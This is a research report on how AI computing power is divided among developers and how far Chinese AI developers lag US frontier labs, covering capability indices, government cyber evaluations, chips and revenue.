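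Nobody has a full breakdown of how the rest of the world's chips are used. Josh You lists likely users, including smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, and AI for images, audio, biology, robotics and recommendations. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Google and Meta used about 1.6 million H100e for their own purposes outside their frontier labs, roughly a sixth of the computing power that the five developers did not use. Google's cloud customers used more, but they included Anthropic, whose chips are already in the table. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

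The leading developers' share has been rising. Their combined computing power grew fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled. Josh You expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep gaining share.

### Why a developer's total is not its training compute

Final training runs take up only a small part of a developer's fleet, because serving users and running experiments need most of the chips.

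Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the final runs of three developers with everything they spent on computing for research and development:

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
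| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final training run from the model's training compute, the likely efficiency of the chips and their hourly rental price. The rest of the money paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the computing operations was probably somewhat higher than their share of the spending.

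Research and development used about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. If final training runs again took a tenth of that half, they used about 5% of OpenAI's total, or the equivalent of 87,000 H100s running all year.

Anthropic puts more of its computing budget into research. According to Epoch AI, it spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

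A developer can move chips from serving users to training if it is willing to lose revenue, so the upper limit on what it could put into a single project is all of its chips. But it may be unable to redirect chips that a cloud company controls and uses to host the developer's models.

### Computing budgets in 2026

The end-2025 estimates are already well out of date. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, according to the research firm Sacra. It spent $18.8 billion over the first nine months, 4.3 times as much as in the same period of 2025.

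Anthropic's computing power has probably grown more slowly than its recent spending on it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's amended share-sale filing that about $5.0 billion of the third-quarter total went to compute on short-term commitments. Anthropic says this costs significantly more than similar compute on its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company plans to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term supply. Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure.

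OpenAI planned a compute budget of $50 billion for 2026, about triple its 2025 figure, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, cited by Epoch AI. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending is nearly $40 billion, so it has closed much of the gap since 2025, when it spent less than half as much as OpenAI. This comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's relative spending, because its figure is a rate from late in the year, inflated by short-term prices, while OpenAI's is a total for the whole year.

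SpaceX has meanwhile become a major supplier of computing power to other developers. In May 2026, it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e, equal to nearly half of SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had expanded enough by mid-2026 to leave SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million H100e even after the Anthropic deal. SpaceX then agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips from October, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. A single contract can therefore change the developers' shares within months, even if no one builds a new data center.

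The supply of chips is also growing very quickly. Broadcom, which helps produce Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. That is more computing power than OpenAI's whole fleet had nine months earlier.

### How much computing power does a frontier model need?

A final training run needs far fewer chips than the leading developers have. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, it completes about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so roughly 29,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in that time. That is 5% of SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and 0.2% of a world total of 16 million.

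Repeating the largest known training run, Grok 4's, would take about 146,000 H100s for 100 days. The roughly 10 million H100e outside the five developers' control could in theory support nearly 70 such runs at once, but they belong to many owners at many sites, and most are in use for other work. Even so, there are enough of them that a small share of the world's computing power does not by itself keep a developer from the frontier.

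Experiments are a bigger obstacle than the final run. If a newcomer had to spend ten times as much on research and development as on the final run, as OpenAI did in 2024, a 10²⁶ FLOP model would need about 290,000 H100e over the same 100 days. Few organizations have that many. But a follower may be able to skip much of the work by learning from published research, rumors or the outputs of stronger models. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers would therefore spend a larger share of their research budgets on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share would be close to OpenAI's without its video models. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

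Z.ai's results suggest that a small budget does not always keep a developer from getting close to the frontier. OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024 was about 23 times as large as Z.ai's over a similar period. But in October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the cybersecurity skills that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. Z.ai's budget has probably grown since it was disclosed but is unlikely to have caught up with OpenAI's.

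Having more computing power doesn't guarantee a leading model. Anthropic probably had less computing power than DeepMind at the end of 2025 and only a little more than Meta's lab, yet by November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100 GPUs and never released it.

Compute share is better evidence of who can run many large experiments at once and serve a powerful model to millions of people. But it is weak evidence that stopping the five developers would stop this work, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their combined 2.9 million H100e. If they gave up their contracts, the owners could rent the same chips to someone else.

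## How is the gap between leading developers and the rest measured?

A developer that took over the leaders' chips would still have to catch up with their models, and how long that took would depend partly on how far behind it started. Researchers measure this distance either as a lag in time or as a score gap, the difference between two models' results on the same test.

Score gaps are easy to calculate but hard to interpret. A gap of five percentage points may be trivial on one test and large on another, and the gap disappears once both models get nearly everything right. Lag, the time other developers take to match the leaders, is measured in the same unit on every test. It is also roughly how much time a pause by the leaders would gain before others caught up.

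A lag measured in months depends on how fast the frontier is moving. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A follower seven points behind would be 14 months behind at the slower pace but six months behind at the faster one. The lag can therefore shrink without the follower getting closer in ability.

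### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, usually stays useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Developers also report results on different benchmarks, so two models may have few tests in common. Psychologists developed item response theory to solve a similar problem in schools, where students sit different exams. The theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time.

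The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to 41 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

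The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a shallow slope, so a model's expected score rises only from 39% to 59% as its ECI rises from 140 to 150. ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so the same improvement raises the expected score from 25% to 72%.

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the test scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the test scores. Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between capability scores are meaningful, so a model at 165 isn't 10% better than GPT-5.

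Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the original version of the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They acknowledge that no single number can fully capture what a model can do, but the method's scores correlate strongly with the length of software tasks that models can complete (R² = 0.85 on a logarithmic scale), a measure that another group developed separately. They also show how to convert a score gap into time. In late 2025, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the paper's scale, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth model was roughly four months behind the first. Google DeepMind funded the paper and employs two of its authors, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

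### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a simpler version of the same approach. It estimates a difficulty for each task instead of each benchmark and leaves out the slope. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is σ(θ − δ).

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on nine benchmarks:

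| Benchmark | Skill | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 74% |
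| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

Combining the results gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek 800, each with a margin of error of 28 points. Under CAISI's formula, a model's odds of success on a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The difficulty cancels out when one model's odds are divided by another's, so the 460-point difference corresponds to the same ratio of odds on every task.

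CAISI says that every 200 points triple the odds, which makes GPT-5.5's odds 3^(460/200), or about 12, times DeepSeek's. The tripling is rounded. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a tenfold increase per 400 points, which gives a ratio of about 14.

If DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 should have a chance of about 93%. On an easier task that DeepSeek solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5's chance is about 99%. The same difference in ability thus appears as a gap of 43 percentage points on one task and 9 on the other. (Ratios calculated from the averages in the table are smaller than 12, because each benchmark mixes tasks that both models solve with tasks that neither does.)

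CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, the model looked more like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek still estimated in the report that its model was about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

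Brand and Lambert (2026) object in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three benchmarks produce most of the difference. The table supports this objection, since DeepSeek trails by 33 to 39 percentage points on the first three benchmarks and by an average of 4 on the other six. The three carry about half the weight because CAISI weights five subject areas equally, and the hacking and reasoning areas each have only one of the nine benchmarks.

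Brand and Lambert also have doubts about each of the three. CAISI ran only part of the hacking benchmark on DeepSeek and estimated the rest. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't check it, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. More generally, CAISI gave the models simple tools and a fixed budget, whereas the models are normally used inside more elaborate coding software that they were trained to work with. Better tools would raise scores, but it isn't clear which side would gain more. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

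CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model properly. Committing in advance is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, and DeepSeek can't claim to have done so for its own selection. But it doesn't settle how much weight hacking or abstract puzzles deserve. A gap of eight months is more credible than one of two, though another equally reasonable weighting could give a somewhat different number.

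Private, or held-out, benchmarks matter because a model may have seen public test questions during training, or its developer may have trained it on very similar ones. Z.ai said its GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8, and found that even the older Opus 4.6 did significantly better than GLM-5.2. Secrecy can't fully explain such gaps, because DeepSeek's largest deficit was on the hacking benchmark, which is public. Many of the public tests on which DeepSeek nearly tied are too easy for current models to show much of a difference.

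### What the AI Index's 2.7% means

Perhaps the best-known figure for the gap between the United States and China is 2.7%, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which concludes that the gap has "effectively closed". *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford's summary of the report, says that the top American model "leads by just 2.7%" but doesn't explain what the percentage measures.

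The figure is based on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings used in chess. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

Dividing a rating gap by a rating makes no sense, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, each model would win exactly as often as before, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.6%. The report gives a 49-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, apparently because the two percentages were calculated using different models' ratings.

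What matters in an Elo system is the difference between ratings, which gives the expected share of wins. For 39 points, it is

1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

The American model should therefore win about 56% of direct comparisons, ignoring ties. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month, so the modest 39-point lead equals roughly five months of progress. This conversion is crude because ratings also depend on which other models are competing and how people vote, but it gives a very different impression of the gap than the 2.7% figure does.

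Arena also measures which answer people prefer, and on an everyday question both models may answer well enough that the difference in their ability hardly affects the choice. Stanford HAI notes research suggesting that some developers' high ratings come partly from adapting their models to the site.

In October 2026, the state-owned China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* that the gap had fallen to "around 3 percent", a record low. Stanford's figure was lower than that seven months earlier, and was 0.4% in February 2025, so the two figures presumably measure different things.

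### Turning a score into months

Even with an agreed set of scores, there are several ways to calculate lag. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro has an ECI of 149.2. No record-setting model had exactly that score, so an analyst can compare it with the last one below, the first one above, or a line fitted through all the record-setters:

| Comparison | Date the frontier was there | Lag at DeepSeek's release |
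|---|---|---|
| Last record-setter below: o3-pro (147.5) | June 10, 2025 | 10.4 months |
| Fitted trend | About July 17, 2025 | 9.2 months |
| First record-setter above: GPT-5 (150.0) | August 7, 2025 | 8.5 months |

All three are close to CAISI's eight months. The uncertainty in DeepSeek's score matters more than the choice among them. The score's 90% interval runs from 147.5 to 151.2, which corresponds to a lag of 7.6 to 10.7 months on the fitted trend.

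Matching to individual models can give unstable lag estimates when releases are unevenly spaced. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored 151.0, less than two points higher. That difference puts it between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, a lag of only 5.0 to 6.4 months. The frontier had barely moved between August and October 2025, so a slightly higher score shortened the lag by several months. On the fitted trend, Kimi K2.6 was 7.6 months behind, much closer to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 9.2. This probably also helps explain why Brand and Lambert cite an ECI gap of 3–7 months, since their figure follows the best open model at each point and DeepSeek V4 Pro wasn't the best on that index.

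A fitted trend avoids these jumps but can miss real ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) prefers trends for measuring the gap but reports both methods. For Moonshot's later model Kimi K3, matching on the ECI gave a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and the trend gave 6.1 months. The choice of index made a bigger difference than the choice of method. On the Artificial Analysis index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the score, matching gave 1.2 to 1.6 months and the trend gave 2.9 months.

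Early scores can also change. Just after Kimi K3 was announced, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for it, while Epoch AI's September data gives 157.3. The 1.8-point difference equals about a month and a half of progress at the recent rate.

All these figures measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. What scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap is how long followers will need to reach the leaders' current level, and therefore how long the leaders could pause before followers caught up. It is longer than the backward-looking gap if followers improve more slowly than the leaders did. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its announcement, with a 90% interval of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Such forecasts are less certain than measurements of the past,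 and they depend on the assumption that followers would keep up their pace without new frontier models to learn from.

### One model can have several lags

Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By that measure, it had no lag. A week later, British and American government testers found it well behind in hacking. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most capable models achieved the most serious kind of software exploit on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's overall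 hacking score has a wide margin of error because it rests on a single benchmark, but the network attack was a separate test and also showed it behind.

Followers can lag less in hacking than they do overall. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to a six-month-old American model overall, but to a four-month-old one in hacking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) matched GLM-5.2 to the same four-month-old model on narrow hacking tasks and found a somewhat longer gap on extended attacks.

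*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. This helps in assessing danger, because a follower's model could be a year behind on average and still have the one skill needed to cause serious harm. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their field.

The available tests may also miss the areas where followers are furthest behind. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) notes that the leading companies are moving into work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where there is little public evidence on how models compare. Lambert expects open models to struggle there, partly because the training data is more private than computer code.

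### Stronger models that nobody outside can test

Public comparisons measure when models came out, not when developers first had them. If leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do, the public lag is too small:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long the leader has a model internally before the public gets a similar one. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use a version of it from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on April 7 and gave access only to selected organizations. The public got a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, three and a half months after the internal version. If the leader has this delay and a follower releases its own models after one month, a public lag of five months would mean a true lag of about seven and a half.

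The delay may have grown since. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders can't score those models on the ECI or work out how many months they would add to the gap. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing alone could add about a month to the true gap.

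## How many Chinese developers are close to the frontier, and how close?

Five Chinese developers have released models less than a year behind the best American ones, and a few more probably have. Only Moonshot, a Beijing startup, has recently come within three months. No Chinese developer has taken the overall lead. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

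Training compute is a poor guide to which Chinese developers are close to the frontier. By mid-2025, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but Moonshot had not. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. That is less than 1% of its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI had released four months earlier, yet the two models' ECI scores were only 2.4 points apart.

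### The developers and their lags

The newest lag estimate is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on November 4, 2026. But customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro online from October 23, so the lag between the two companies was 52 days, or 1.7 months.

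Evidence on the other developers is older or rougher:

| Developer | Recent leading model | Release | Best available lag estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 1.7 months, from Raschka's data |
| ByteDance | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | By March 2026 | About 5 months, a crude conversion from Arena ratings |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | July 2026 | 5–6 months for the older Qwen3-Max |
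| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | By August 2026 | 6 months for the older GLM-5.2, by CAISI's tests |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8–9 months, by CAISI's tests and the ECI trend |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | By October 2026 | No estimate in months |

The Alibaba figure comes from Epoch AI's scores. Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025 version) and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). Alibaba has released newer models since, so its current lag could be quite different.

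Z.ai's GLM-5.3 may also lag the frontier by less time than GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 completed 34.5% of the tasks in a coding test, compared with 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 39.5% for Claude Fable 5. But Z.ai designed the test, and CAISI found that Z.ai's coding claims for GLM-5.2 were too generous.

Xiaomi, best known for its phones, also appears to be one of the stronger Chinese AI developers. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro first among the models that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Without dates and scores, however, this ranking doesn't show how many months Xiaomi is behind the frontier.

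MiniMax probably belongs on the list too. Epoch AI includes it among China's six leading AI firms, but a good part of its business has been video generation and companion apps, which general capability tests don't measure.

More companies are entering the field. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* says the arrival of three newcomers is as if Apple, DoorDash and Epic Games were building their own language models. The comparison fits Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the game studio miHoYo. According to Fortune (2026), Tencent had one of the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, at one point in July 2026. Usage there depends heavily on price, so it is only weak evidence of capability.

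### Counting with different cutoffs

With a cutoff of three months, the count is one or zero, depending on the date. Moonshot qualified when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. By December 3, 93 days had passed since an American model first reached K3.1 Pro's score, and Moonshot had released nothing better, so it was just outside the cutoff. The measured gap also depends on the index. The previous model, Kimi K3, was 3.1 months behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out, but scaling01's estimates from the ECI put it 4.4 to 6.1 months behind.

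With a six-month cutoff, about three Chinese developers count as close to the frontier. Moonshot qualifies, and ByteDance and Alibaba probably did when last measured. Z.ai is borderline because GLM-5.2 came out six months and five days after GPT-5.2, the OpenAI model that CAISI judged most similar to it.

Extending the cutoff to twelve months behind the frontier adds DeepSeek, making five developers with some measured lag. Xiaomi and MiniMax probably bring the total to seven. It could be higher if Tencent's and Meituan's models are as capable as their size and popularity suggest.

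All these lags except Moonshot's 93 days are measured on the day of release, when they are smallest. Each then grows by a day every day until the developer releases a better model.

For anyone hoping to prevent harm by stopping the American leaders, how close the nearest Chinese developer is matters more than how many there are, because one developer is enough to continue the work. But removing that developer would gain little time if others were just behind it. At the end of 2025, the best models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were within 0.7 points of each other on the ECI, or less than three weeks of progress at the recent rate. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model of November 2025 and noted that more Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier. By June 2026, Z.ai probably had the most capable open-weight model in the world, and a month later Moonshot had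 regained the lead.

### How the gap has changed

The lags of the leading Chinese models have moved up and down since the start of 2025:

| Release | Model | Lag at release | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months | Progress Index |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | About 7 months | ECI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
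| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3.1 months | Progress Index |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4–6.1 months | ECI |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months | Progress Index |

(The Progress Index figures are Raschka's and start from the day the weights came out.)

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Lambert wrote in the newsletter Interconnects that it was a true frontier model and would bring open models closer to the leaders than at any time since DeepSeek-R1. Lambert thought DeepSeek had succeeded with R1 by adopting a new idea, reasoning models, unusually quickly, while Moonshot had succeeded through the ordinary work of improving data, algorithms and training tools, with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic.

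Moonshot's own results don't support the stronger claim that China had caught up, made in headlines such as Axios's "China just erased America's AI lead". Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5, which had been public for five weeks by then, on 12. A September estimate by Mozilla, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, falls between the two sets of figures for Kimi K3 in the table.

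American companies then released several strong models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon in October. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) described these as gloomy months for Chinese AI, in which developers mostly released "Flash" models, designed for speed and low cost. Some people took the lull as proof that Chinese labs could advance only by copying American models.

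Moonshot AI ended the lull on October 23 with the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it gave Kimi K3 much more post-training, mainly practice on tasks from hundreds of fields, rather than training a new model from scratch. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just below Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%.

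Willison (2026) reported on launch day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each had 53. Before the launch, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best closed one.

The lead was back to 11 or 12 points six weeks later, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The size of the gap therefore depends a great deal on who released a model most recently. An observer who checked only in late October would have thought China had nearly caught up, and one who checked in early October or early December would have thought it was well behind. (Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in this index, so scores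 from different months may not be perfectly comparable.)

### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

The strongest evidence that Kimi K3 had not caught up comes from the government hacking tests. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public test of how well models can turn known software flaws into working exploits. The leading American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

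Kimi K3 also trailed some older American models. Earlier in July, CAISI had measured ExploitBench scores of 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, so a general comparison would have been misleading about which model was better at this dangerous skill. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one CAISI evaluation and 24% in the other, so comparisons between the two are slightly imprecise.

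In the simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. Kimi K3 was much less reliable, but an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself once given access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks would often be harder to attack.

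The tests compare the models' capabilities, but the practical gap for someone with bad intentions was smaller than the scores suggest. The testers used the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, while the publicly available versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the hacking tasks.

### Chips and data centers

Chinese developers are much further behind in computing power than in model quality. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China as level with the United States and its allies in AI models but far behind in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

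Epoch AI's estimates of developers' chip fleets cover only American companies, so the best evidence on Chinese computing power comes from spending and from individual sites. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and puts the Chinese build-out at 15–20% of the American one. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, describes Chinese spending as an order of magnitude lower than American spending. Alibaba, one of the biggest spenders, invested 126 billion yuan (about $19 billion) in the year to March 2026. Anthropic spent almost exactly that much on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic rents most of its chips, while Alibaba buys equipment for its cloud customers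 as well as itself.

China's share of computing power may be even smaller than its share of spending, because American export controls keep its companies from buying the best chips freely. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They estimate that it has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. They blame export controls for Huawei's chips being slower and less efficient than Nvidia's.

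Epoch AI concluded from more than 1,600 job advertisements that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba still rely on Nvidia chips while they explore domestic alternatives. But Meituan said in 2026 that it had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made processors. If that is right, export controls no longer prevent large training runs in China, though they probably still make such runs slower and more expensive.

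A developer with less computing power can partly make up for it by using a larger share for training. DeepSeek puts more than 70% of its computing power into training, whereas OpenAI used about half of its own for all research and development in 2025. Other companies can run DeepSeek's open-weight models for customers, which leaves DeepSeek with fewer users to serve.

### Revenue and investment

The same arrangement costs DeepSeek most of its potential income. It receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, according to Epoch AI research described by 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Chinese developers also charge much less than American ones, and few of their consumers pay.

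Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026, the annualized figures were roughly:

| Company | Annualized AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
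| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The six Chinese firms' total of about $11 billion is less than a third of Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Rhodium Group reached a similar total, $10.7 billion, for these six and the video company Kuaishou.

The DeepSeek figure is doubtful. Fortune (2026) cites a report that the company had revenue of $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about $120 million a year. Its sales would have had to rise about eightfold to reach an annual rate of $1 billion by September.

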